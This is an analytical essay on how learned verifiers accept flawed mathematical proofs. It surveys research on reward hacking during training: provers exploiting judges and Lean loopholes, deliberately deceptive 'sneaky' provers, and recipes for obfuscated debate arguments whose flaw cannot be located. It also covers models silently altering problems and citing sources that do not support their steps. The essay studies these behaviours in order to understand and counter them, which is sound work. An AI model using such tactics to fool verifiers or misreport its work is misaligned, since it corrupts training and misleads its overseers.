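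In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Six used starting models with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in all six. The other four repeated earlier runs with one pattern blocked, and exposure was right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted responses with the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's responses in general, so using the pattern gave the model little advantage.

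Initial exposure did not predict whether the second pattern would later replace the first. This happened in three of the six two-pattern runs, although the second pattern's initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. In all three, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, so only something the judge accepts more often can still spread. In the example above, omitted cases could spread first and then lose ground to misquoted theorems, if the prover still wrote proofs that misquoted them.

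These results come from one small model trained for a few hundred steps, and the patterns were meaningless strings that the researchers had deliberately made more common. A mathematical flaw is harder to quantify, because a verifier may accept an omitted case in one proof and notice it in another. The experiment supports the reasoning about exposure, but we can't use it to calculate the exposure of any error in a real proof.

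### Random errors and errors a prover can learn

Wrong verdicts do less harm when they are random. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it doesn't depend on anything in the response except whether the response is correct. Random errors shrink the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect responses by the factor

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

and training still favours correct responses as long as J is positive. Under the stricter marking scheme that Gonzalez and colleagues tried, J was about 0.55 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.25 for Llama 4 Maverick. If these judges made only random errors, a prover could learn from either of them, though more slowly from Llama. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

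A systematic error can do far more damage at a modest rate, because the prover can learn to trigger it. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues (also described by Gupta and Joshi), a planted error triggered by "python" cut the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't exploit a planted error that worked only half the time. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the same kind of selection led the prover to exploit loopholes in the code around Lean, and its training pass rate surged at about the 80th step.

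Outside mathematics, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a model's reasons as well as its answers. The model had to explain why security software allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that settled the decision. A program could list every smallest set of features that was enough to settle it, so the researchers knew exactly how good each explanation was. They then trained the model with several deliberately weakened verifiers.

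One of these checked whether the named features were enough but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Its reward from the weakened verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Random errors only weakened learning, and using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm. A proof verifier that checked only whether the necessary facts appear somewhere in the text might encourage similar padding.

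Accepted errors don't always become more common during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and science questions, with a judge giving credit for each criterion it decided an answer met. With a strong judge, a reference panel rejected 15% to 28% of the newly credited criteria, and this share did not rise during training. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions.

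Developers can also change how the prover learns. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a judge that was given the answers. The model's true accuracy collapsed as it began to exploit the judge. They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty that steers training away from places where the reward changes sharply. The idea is that many exploits depend on narrow quirks of the judge, such as unusual formatting. Ackermann and colleagues do not show that the penalty helps when a judge makes the same mistake across a wide range of responses, as a verifier that consistently overlooks omitted cases might.

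### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which wrong responses make up a growing share of those a verifier accepts. It assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that training proceeds smoothly, without random variation.

Call the correct responses G, the accepted errors H and the rejected responses N. For each group, let s be the change to the model's internal numbers that raises the group's probability fastest (the gradient of its log-probability), and let q now be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

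(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. This could happen if a prover learned to write arguments that look complete, which would help its wrong proofs as well as its right ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows as errors become more common.

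The condition is easy to work out for a toy model that chooses among a correct proof, a wrong proof that the verifier accepts and a proof that it rejects, with a separate parameter controlling the probability of each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the errors' share of accepted proofs grows only if it is already more than half. Errors won't be the majority on a problem the prover can usually solve, but they easily could be on one it can hardly ever solve, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about hard problems. A real prover uses the same parameters for all its proofs, so the share can also start growing from a much lower level.

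Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even with every response, verdict and internal number saved. Training responds only to verdicts, so the record, including any rise in reward, would look the same whether all the accepted proofs were right or some were wrong. Detecting the errors requires independently checking whether some of the accepted responses are correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, they used such audits to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and made correct responses more common.

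### Deceptive provers as a source of training data

Another way to use independently known answers is to train a prover to deceive the verifier, then train the verifier on the solutions that fooled it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. They trained one model to play two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.

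In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trained against that verifier in both roles, and its new solutions were added to the examples used to train the next verifier. Both models restarted from their original state each round, so only the collected examples carried over.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained deceptive provers. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover so similar to the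 verifier can more easily predict its mistakes.

Early deceptive solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to be mostly sound with a single error, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 rated short portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low. People checking the solutions under time pressure also labelled fewer of them correctly in later rounds, although the researchers say this part of the study had design flaws.

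These subtle errors came from training with a reward that required the solution to be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a persuasive prover, which had no incentive to be wrong. In each round, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. When they added its mistakes to the verifier's training data, the next verifier generally took longer to fool.

The method reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Its own version of the game, from 2026, divides the work between two models. A solver trains only for correct answers, and a translator rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check. The translator loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing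 arguments for wrong answers, and receives the true answer so that it can avoid it.

The translated solutions were 56.9% correct on a school mathematics test, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained in the ordinary way reached only 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but with only two rounds, this is modest evidence that the verifier became more robust. Nobody tested whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

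Both versions define correctness by the final answer, so they don't train verifiers to reject bad proofs of true theorems, such as Kempe's proof of the four color theorem. To use the method on proofs, developers would need experts or Lean to label them as correct or incorrect.

Telling a model to deceive is easier than training it to, but it is a weaker test of the verifier. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it before deciding. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when the prover's instructions explained that the verifier was weaker and asked for a convincing defence. The prover did not learn from its successes, so these rates are weak evidence of what a prover trained against the same verifier could achieve.

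### Whether subtle mathematical errors grow

The closest evidence comes from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained two small models on school mathematics, with several language models as judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang did not plant any patterns or reward the trained models for being wrong.

The judges accepted more solutions as training went on, but accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve with any of them, and it fell with the weaker ones. The strongest judge, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 47% after 100 to 150 steps, while the model still solved about a third of the problems. The other judges ended up accepting between 76% and 99% of wrong answers. When the answer key was used as the reward instead, the larger model improved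 by about five percentage points, so the judges were probably the reason it had not improved before. The smaller model did not clearly improve with the answer key either.

The accepted wrong solutions were fluent and looked ordinary. One correctly works out that Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. Wang classified 220 accepted solutions that had counted as wrong and found a wrong setup in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The solutions were not unusually long, and Wang found no meaningless strings of the kind Lyu and colleagues studied.

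So ordinary mathematical mistakes can spread in training without anyone planting them. In Wang's experiments, the acceptance of wrong answers took an average of 13 to 49 steps, depending on the model and judge, to rise 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. Lyu and colleagues' unseeded models exploited nothing in 300 steps. The judges in that study had the correct answer, so they seldom accepted an ordinary wrong one, and the models almost never wrote the strings that could pass. Wang's judges had no correct answer to compare with, and a proof verifier usually has none either, so the flaws it misses may already be common in the prover's work.

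Wang's judges were small, though, and had to answer yes or no without working through the solution. A wrong sum is also easy to find, unlike Dulac's inference from a zero expansion. A better verifier would catch such slips, but mistakes may become harder to catch as provers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment, which involved no training, where a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

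A rewarded mistake becomes a habit only if it also carries over to new problems. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs that taught models either to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know". When they rewarded arbitrarily chosen wrong answers, the models memorized those answers but showed no such preference on new questions. Judgements about a whole kind of question did spread. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, and a model trained with it then declined to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known. The form of an answer spread too. In all eight runs that rewarded long answers, the models gave long answers to new questions.

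If a similar pattern holds for proofs, a prover rewarded for one false lemma would probably not repeat it elsewhere, but one rewarded for skipping awkward cases might skip them in many proofs. None of these experiments trained a model to write proofs, so it is only an inference that subtle errors would become more common in them. To test this, experts would need to classify the flaws in a prover's accepted proofs before and after training against the same fixed verifier.

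## The argument from historical errors to learned verifiers

The training experiments so far used numerical answers, factual questions and short explanations, so a forecast about proofs has to rest on an argument. The argument from the historical record has four premises:

1. The record of accepted but wrong proofs shows which kinds of flaw competent readers miss.
2. Learned verifiers, which train on mathematics that people wrote and grades that people gave, miss some of the same kinds.
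3. Provers write flaws of these kinds often enough to earn rewards for them.
4. Training makes a prover more likely to write whatever earns rewards.

The conclusion is that the flaws mathematicians missed are among those that persuasive provers will come to use.

As stated, all four premises could be true and the conclusion false. For example, verifiers might resemble mathematicians only in overlooking missing cases, while provers seldom omit a case but often misquote theorems. The argument works only if provers make at least one kind of error that both people and verifiers miss. Gonzalez and colleagues' test contains an example. All five provers left out the condition that a graph be connected, and a judge gave one of those proofs a score of 0.9. Referees have also passed many theorems with a missing condition. One verdict on one proof is weak evidence, but it shows that provers can make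 a kind of error that both people and verifiers miss.

### What the record measures

An error enters the record only if someone wrote it, readers accepted it and someone later exposed it. For each kind of flaw,

recorded errors = number of proofs × w × a × d

where w is the share of proofs that contain the flaw, a is the share of those that readers accept, and d is the share of the accepted ones that someone later exposes. The invented figures below, for 100,000 proofs, show how little the final count reveals about any one of the three rates.

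| Flaw | Written (w) | Accepted (a) | Exposed (d) | Accepted errors | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 5% | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Y | 0.5% | 80% | 25% | 400 | 100 |
| Z | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | about 1 |

A historian would find X and Y equally common, although readers are sixteen times as likely to accept Y. They might never learn of Z, which accounts for 60% of the accepted errors. Someone designing a verifier wants to know a, which isn't in the historical record.

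Flaws like Z probably exist. Gwern describes two proofs that Isaac Newton gave for the same answer to a probability problem. The first listed the possibilities and was correct, but the second, which was more abstract, was completely wrong, and readers missed the error for more than 250 years. Because the answer was right, checking it by calculation could not expose the bad proof. The literature may still contain many undetected bad proofs of true theorems, and these could matter more for verifiers than the errors already found.

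The argument can survive this objection because it needs only to show that competent readers can miss a given kind of flaw. If that kind of flaw appears in the record at all, then w, a and d were all above zero, which is enough to show this. Repeated cases are better evidence than single ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an early version of their 1979 essay, report that many well-known mathematicians rediscovered Kempe's faulty proof and convinced colleagues that they had solved the four colour problem. Different authors made the mistake and different readers accepted it, so one careless referee can't explain its acceptance.

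Researchers can also examine papers that nobody suspected, as Browning and colleagues did with fifty theorems from the *Annals*. One of the seven that were false as printed gives an upper bound on a positive probability. The bound includes the factor log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ = 1, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. Readers presumably assumed this condition without noticing.

This kind of sample can include errors that nobody had previously discovered, but the number found then depends on the auditor's detection rate. An AI auditor finds only the errors it can recognize, which also limits larger surveys such as Rivin's.

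We may learn little about readers from some recorded errors, because hardly anyone read the proof. The most informative errors are in arguments we know people studied, such as Voevodsky's paper on motivic cohomology and Baker's argument about completely invariant regions.

### Do verifiers miss what people miss?

When an expert overlooks a flaw and grades a proof as correct, a verifier trained on that grade is rewarded for overlooking the flaw too. Verifiers also learn from published mathematics, where undetected false steps look just like sound ones. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that wrong solutions that were harder for small verifiers to detect were also harder for people to detect. But their study used school mathematics problems and hurried readers, who are a poor stand-in for specialists.

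Some judges also make mistakes that no referee would. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of problems. A judge that does this may have little in common with a mathematician, but it could still miss the errors that mathematicians miss. The strange mistakes are easier to fix, since anyone can see that "{" is not an answer. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other twelve strings. Failure to notice a missing case is likely to last longer, because only someone who understands the mathematics can recognize it. However, these judges compared answers with a key, which is a different task from reading a proof.

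The more serious objection is that a model can recheck a proof as often as its developers like, while a referee has about ten hours. A model can also check a proof in parts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method in which a language model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the results cited in it are correct but verifying that their conditions hold. It then decides whether the problems it found are serious enough to reject the proof.

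In one contest proof, an early lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it showed that all non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The method caught this mistake, which resembles Roby's misquotation of a standard fact. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, it also found more of the known errors than a model that judged the original text directly.

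These results weaken the premise about verifiers. A model need not skim the second half of a paper, so weaknesses that come from a referee's lack of time may not carry over. Developers can also hide the author's name from the model. But the mathematicians who adapted Baker's argument worked with it in detail and still overlooked the missing case. Rereading may not supply a missing idea, and in Kong and colleagues' tests, repeated passes often accepted the same invalid proofs.

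Rewriting a proof can hide a flaw if the model adds a missing condition, as a charitable reader would. The method has an optional step that compares the rewritten proof with the original to catch such changes. Historical errors that readers missed despite close study are a better guide to verifiers' weaknesses than those missed because nobody read the proof.

### Sincere errors and selected errors

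Models do make the kinds of errors found in the historical cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that gives a model a false statement based on a recent paper and asks for a proof. Some models add an assumption or reinterpret a concept, describe the change as "standard", and prove the altered statement. Sometimes the change is so small that the altered statement still contradicts the original paper. An author who leaves a necessary condition out of a theorem makes a similar mistake, since in both cases the proof doesn't match the stated theorem. Asking for a proof of a false statement encourages such changes, so the test doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary work.

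A more basic difficulty is that the historical authors were trying to be right. Mathematicians normally remove errors they notice, so a published error has usually fooled its author first. The historical record therefore omits most flaws that would fool a reader but not the author. Training against a learned verifier could make those flaws common too, because the reward depends only on the verifier's verdict. A model might write a flawed step even if it would recognize the flaw when asked.

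Mathematicians also face selection, because accepted papers lead to jobs and students copy their teachers' methods, but this selection is weak. A mathematician submits perhaps a few hundred papers in a lifetime, and a refuted theorem can damage the author's reputation years later. In each of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the judge scored 76,800 responses in 300 steps, and no response lost its reward because of a later refutation.

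This difference makes the historical record incomplete, but the record is still relevant. A prover must write an error at least once before training can reward it. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their meaningless strings, but Wang's models made ordinary mathematical mistakes unprompted. At the start of training, a prover writes like the human texts it learned from and probably makes many of the same mistakes. Selection then changes how common each mistake is.

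A persuasive prover also earns the full reward for a correct proof, so it has a reason to rely on flaws mainly when it can't find a correct argument, or is much less likely to find one than to get a flawed one accepted. Historical authors were in a similar position when they worked on problems at the limit of what they could prove.

### What acceptance reinforces

The premise about training nearly describes the algorithm, but training makes a flaw more common only if the verifier accepts proofs containing it more often than the prover's other attempts at the same problems.

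In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments in which a Google DeepMind team trained models on competition mathematics with a language model as the judge. In every setup the team tried, a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. The model's reward kept rising, but its true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless developers add something to prevent it.

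The researchers added an opponent that criticizes each solution before the judge decides. Accuracy then reached a higher peak and levelled off there, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. But the opponent also exploited the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed until the team limited the length of the opponent's visible criticism. Developers can therefore weaken the link between a judge accepting errors and a model learning them, though this defence only partly did so.

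Selection can favour errors even without training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* reports that choosing the best of several outputs by a judge's score can overfit the judge. Suppose a prover writes 100 proofs of hard theorems and ten are correct. A verifier that accepts every correct proof and 20% of the wrong ones will accept ten correct proofs and 18 wrong ones, so about 64% of the accepted proofs are wrong. Training repeats this selection many times and changes what the prover writes next.

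### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

An opponent helps only if it can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people who argued for opposite answers to physics questions before a less expert judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can feasibly compute where the flaw is.

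Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody could find those factors when Barnes and Christiano were writing. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about where the factors are.

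They also give a recipe in formal logic. To argue for a false statement F, choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claim both

A

and

A ⇒ F

where ⇒ means "implies". Together these prove F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. Finding the false claim means settling A.

The dishonest debater can then defend A by picking another uncertain statement B and claiming both B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on B. If A is true, both are true. The debater can split A ⇒ F in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it, and the honest debater can only point out that each claim has a small chance of being wrong.

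A long honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge. If each of a proof's 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has about a 37% chance. An opponent can always suggest that one of the steps is wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to search it for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it contains many. Few mathematical proofs are robust in this sense, because one false step usually invalidates them.

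*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One model divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. However, the method rejects even a correct argument if its conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in those estimates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise says the 2025 method avoids obfuscated arguments only for problems that have a sufficiently stable division into parts. Many long proofs may not have such a division.

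### Historical cases that come close

Barnes and Christiano mention wrong proofs that people believed for years as a reason to take the problem of obfuscated arguments seriously. In most of the recorded cases, however, the argument was not obfuscated, and people missed a flaw they could have found. A specialist who stopped to check Lebesgue's rule about projections, for example, could have refuted it in one line.

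The closest match is a story told by DeMillo and colleagues. Two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, calculated the same homotopy group, an algebraic record of how spheres can map into a space, and got contradictory results. They exchanged their long proofs, and although each team had every reason to find an error in the other's, neither could. A third team then obtained the American result, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider. Mathematicians then had reason to think a particular proof was wrong but couldn't say where. DeMillo and colleagues give no names or references for the story, so it is hard to check. Before the third calculation, the case also lacked a defining feature of an obfuscated argument, because neither team knew which conclusion was false.

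A much better documented case is Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, which Simpson refuted without locating the mistake in its proof. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky spent years going through the details without much progress. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now warns that Simpson showed the theorem to be false, and refers readers to Simpson's book rather than to a faulty line in the proof. But for years the two sides disagreed about whether the proof had a flaw. Hadzihasanovic eventually found the false sentence, which shows that finding it was difficult but feasible.

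A proof's length alone can hide a flaw. DeMillo and colleagues mention John Britton's 300-page proof in group theory, which contained an error that only a very careful analysis of an induction through many linked lemmas could reveal. Someone did find the error, so it was not obfuscated in the strict sense.

The lack of an exact match is only weak evidence that such proofs are rare. A flaw that nobody can locate can enter the record only if someone separately refutes the conclusion, which is impossible when the theorem is true. So d is close to zero for obfuscated proofs of true theorems.

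Sincere authors probably write few such proofs, though, because writing one requires asserting claims that the author thinks are no more likely to be true than false. A persuasive prover might come to write them without planning to hide an error, if its verifier accepts plausible lemmas without proof. People built Barnes and Christiano's examples on purpose, so it is a conjecture that training would produce similar ones.

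### The claim that survives

Historical errors support the conclusion that some kinds of flaw mathematicians missed despite close study are likely to get past a learned verifier too. Training will make these flaws more common if the prover already writes them and the verifier accepts proofs containing them more often than the prover's other attempts. Provers may also learn flaws that appear nowhere in the historical record, including some that no sincere author would have left in a paper.

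How often each kind of flaw appears in the historical record is almost no help in predicting which will spread first or furthest. Developers can measure the two rates that matter for a particular prover and verifier by having experts label the flaws in a sample of proofs before training begins. They don't have to wait decades for someone to expose the errors, but their measurements will still miss any flaw the experts overlook.

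## The predicted flaws compared with those seen in AI proofs

The historical cases suggest six flaws to look for in AI-written proofs:

1. The proof relies on a result that is false, misquoted or missing a condition it needs, as Roby's did.
2. It extends an argument to a new setting without giving the details, like Gödel's remark about equality.
3. It leaves out a case, as the classification of finite simple groups did with M₂₂.
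4. It combines two steps that work only separately, like Kempe's colour swaps.
5. It proves a slightly different statement, or gets a condition wrong, as Huppert's textbook did.
6. It uses length or fluent writing in place of a reason, which can reassure a reader who doesn't check the step.

Mathematicians and AI researchers reported all six predicted flaws in AI proofs in 2025 and 2026. None of these reports compares a prover's flaws before and after training against a learned verifier, so it is still untested whether such training makes any of the six more common.

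### The First Proof assessments

Much of the best evidence comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in *First Proof* (2026), and they later added their solutions and comments.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on February 14. According to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI at first believed its attempt at Problem 2, a question in representation theory, was probably correct. By February 20, after reading the official comments and other mathematicians' analysis, it had concluded that the attempt was wrong. It still thought at least five others were probably right, and Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that expert review supported about five. The mistaken belief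 was OpenAI's own and lasted at most six days, so this isn't an accepted but wrong proof, but it does show that a wrong AI proof can convince the people who produced it, even after they used a second model to help verify it.

The second batch was a more formal test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems and received 39 solutions. At least two specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen solutions passed, needing at most minor revisions, and 22 failed. Nine of the failures came from one system, Momus, whose developers reported technical faults during its run.

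These systems date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third batch, released in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The problems and the scoring had changed, so comparing the two batches doesn't show how fast the systems improved.

First Proof's referees caught the flaws described below. Their reports therefore show what provers write, and only sometimes what a learned verifier would accept.

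### Citations that do not support the proof

A verifier has to open the source to catch a bad citation, compare its wording with the quotation, and check that the new problem meets every condition of the cited result. Judging by the editors' summaries, the decisive step in nine of the 22 failed solutions relied on a source that did not establish it. Without Momus, the count is seven of 13.

The mistake most like Roby's was in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 5, which asks whether an equation driven by random noise has at most one invariant measure (a probability distribution that doesn't change over time). The solution needed a certain property to hold for every starting state, and quoted a theorem as proving this. The theorem proves it only for almost every starting state, which allows exceptions with probability zero. ChatGPT had called this property the "key point", and the editors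 thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

On Problem 2, Momus misapplied a correct theorem. The problem concerns how short a paper Möbius band (a strip joined into a loop with a half twist) can be for its width. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had proved a lower bound for bands that bend without stretching. But the problem allows maps that shorten some edges of the paper and lengthen others, so his theorem doesn't apply, although parts of its proof can be adapted.

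On Problem 3, two systems each relied on two lemmas that do not seem to appear in the papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the lemmas in one solution. In the other solution, even a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply a version of an open conjecture.

The academic systems had tried to check their citations, yet Abouzaid and colleagues still found many failures. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter approach in *QED*, a paper on a system of the same name in which AI agents write and check proofs of open problems. The system is separate from the QEDBench test of judges. Its verifier must confirm that a source exists, that the title and authors match, that the theorem appears at the cited location, that the wording agrees, and that all the conditions hold. Before adding a dedicated check, An and colleagues found faults in a "high percentage" of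 citations, but they give no figure. In a later test, when they removed the required citation format, the prover sometimes misstated a theorem and applied it wrongly.

We know less about how often bad citations get past a good verifier. In Kong and colleagues' test, almost none of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted misapplied a theorem, but that error may have been rare among the test's proofs to begin with.

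### Extensions and unsupported claims

A verifier could catch an error like Gödel's by treating every "the same argument works" as a gap until someone writes the argument out. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines claims that a proof depends on but neither proves nor cites. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to prove three problems from First Proof's first batch. The model is weaker than those First Proof tested, and all eight of its attempts failed. A manual check found at least one such claim in each attempt.

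One problem is to determine whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events. They do not, but one attempt concluded that they do, based on the claim that the original distribution is equivalent in this sense to a simpler, well-understood one. This claim, presented as "a fundamental result", is false in three dimensions, the case in the problem. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it.

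Two attempts at another problem were closer to Gödel's remark. Both applied results from a familiar setting in algebraic topology, unchanged, to a more general one, with no mention that this was an extension. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried an automatic check that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had an AI judge assess each one. It found unsupported claims in four of the eight proofs but missed these two, because neither contained a phrase it flagged. If training penalized only the phrases, a prover could learn to leave them out and keep the gaps.

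Broader classifications suggest that unsupported reasoning is common, but they don't count extensions separately. In updated results for *IMProofBench* (2025), where the problem writers also classified the errors, 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers contained logical errors, including unfounded assumptions and false implications. Each of the other kinds of error appeared in fewer than 20% of answers.

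### Omitted cases

A verifier is more likely to notice a missing case if it lists the cases before it reads the proof. QED requires the prover to divide the theorem into a tree of smaller goals, and the verifier checks that each division is valid and that the proof addresses every goal. This exposes a case that the prover listed but did not address. If the prover and verifier both rely on the same false claim, as people did with M₂₂, the tree can look complete when it isn't.

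AI provers do leave out parts of proofs, though the documented examples are cruder than the one about M₂₂. On Problem 6 of the second batch, Momus divided the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and finished with an unjustified claim. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which sorts AI errors into ten kinds, includes proofs that show "A implies B" when the problem asks for "A if and only if B". Kong and colleagues also told their annotators to treat a missing direction as a fatal error. Neither category separates out proofs that miss an unusual case, so we can't tell how common those are.

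AI judges can also report a missing case when no case is missing. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The other three reports concerned proofs of two propositions about squares and cubes. The judge had compared these proofs with the longer ones in Thomas Heath's edition and marked them down for omitting cubes, but the statements given to the prover did not ask about cubes. A verifier that takes its list of cases from a reference proof instead of the statement may reject correct proofs.

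### Steps that work only separately

A verifier that checks each step against the original colouring will approve both of Kempe's swaps. To catch the error, it has to check the second swap against the colouring produced by the first.

The clearest AI example comes from Problem 8 of the first batch, which concerns surfaces made of flat faces in four-dimensional space. Each face satisfies a geometric condition called Lagrangian, and four faces meet at every corner. The problem asks whether such a surface can always be smoothed without breaking the condition. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe an AI attempt that correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner after moving the corner's neighbourhood into a standard position. The attempt omitted a check that the moves for different corners agree where the neighbourhoods overlap. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, considers this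 kind of gap especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

Dehn's proof was also convincing near each crossing but failed for the surface as a whole. However, the AI case is a single example, and no test shows how often learned verifiers accept such errors.

### Proofs of an altered statement

An and colleagues observed models changing a problem and proving the new version. A model might strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or prove a special case and present it as the whole theorem. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* gives the example of a model that has to prove an infinite series has a finite sum but shows only that its terms approach zero. This is not enough, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also approach zero, yet the sum grows without limit.

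First Proof has more advanced examples. One first-batch problem asks for a random process connected with a particular family of polynomials. In some attempts, the model silently replaced that family with a better-known one, solving a problem whose answer was already known. On Problem 4 of the second batch, one system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. In *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level combinatorics, 20.0% of the proofs that lost marks proved or optimized the wrong thing. The most common failure, at 41.2%, was missing the main idea.

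An and colleagues describe altering the problem as a form of reward hacking, because a verifier that checks only the reasoning would accept a correct proof of an easier statement. Training against such a verifier could plausibly encourage these changes, but they only observed finished models, so their evidence doesn't show that rewards caused them. A model could also misread a problem, or switch to an easier one when it gets stuck.

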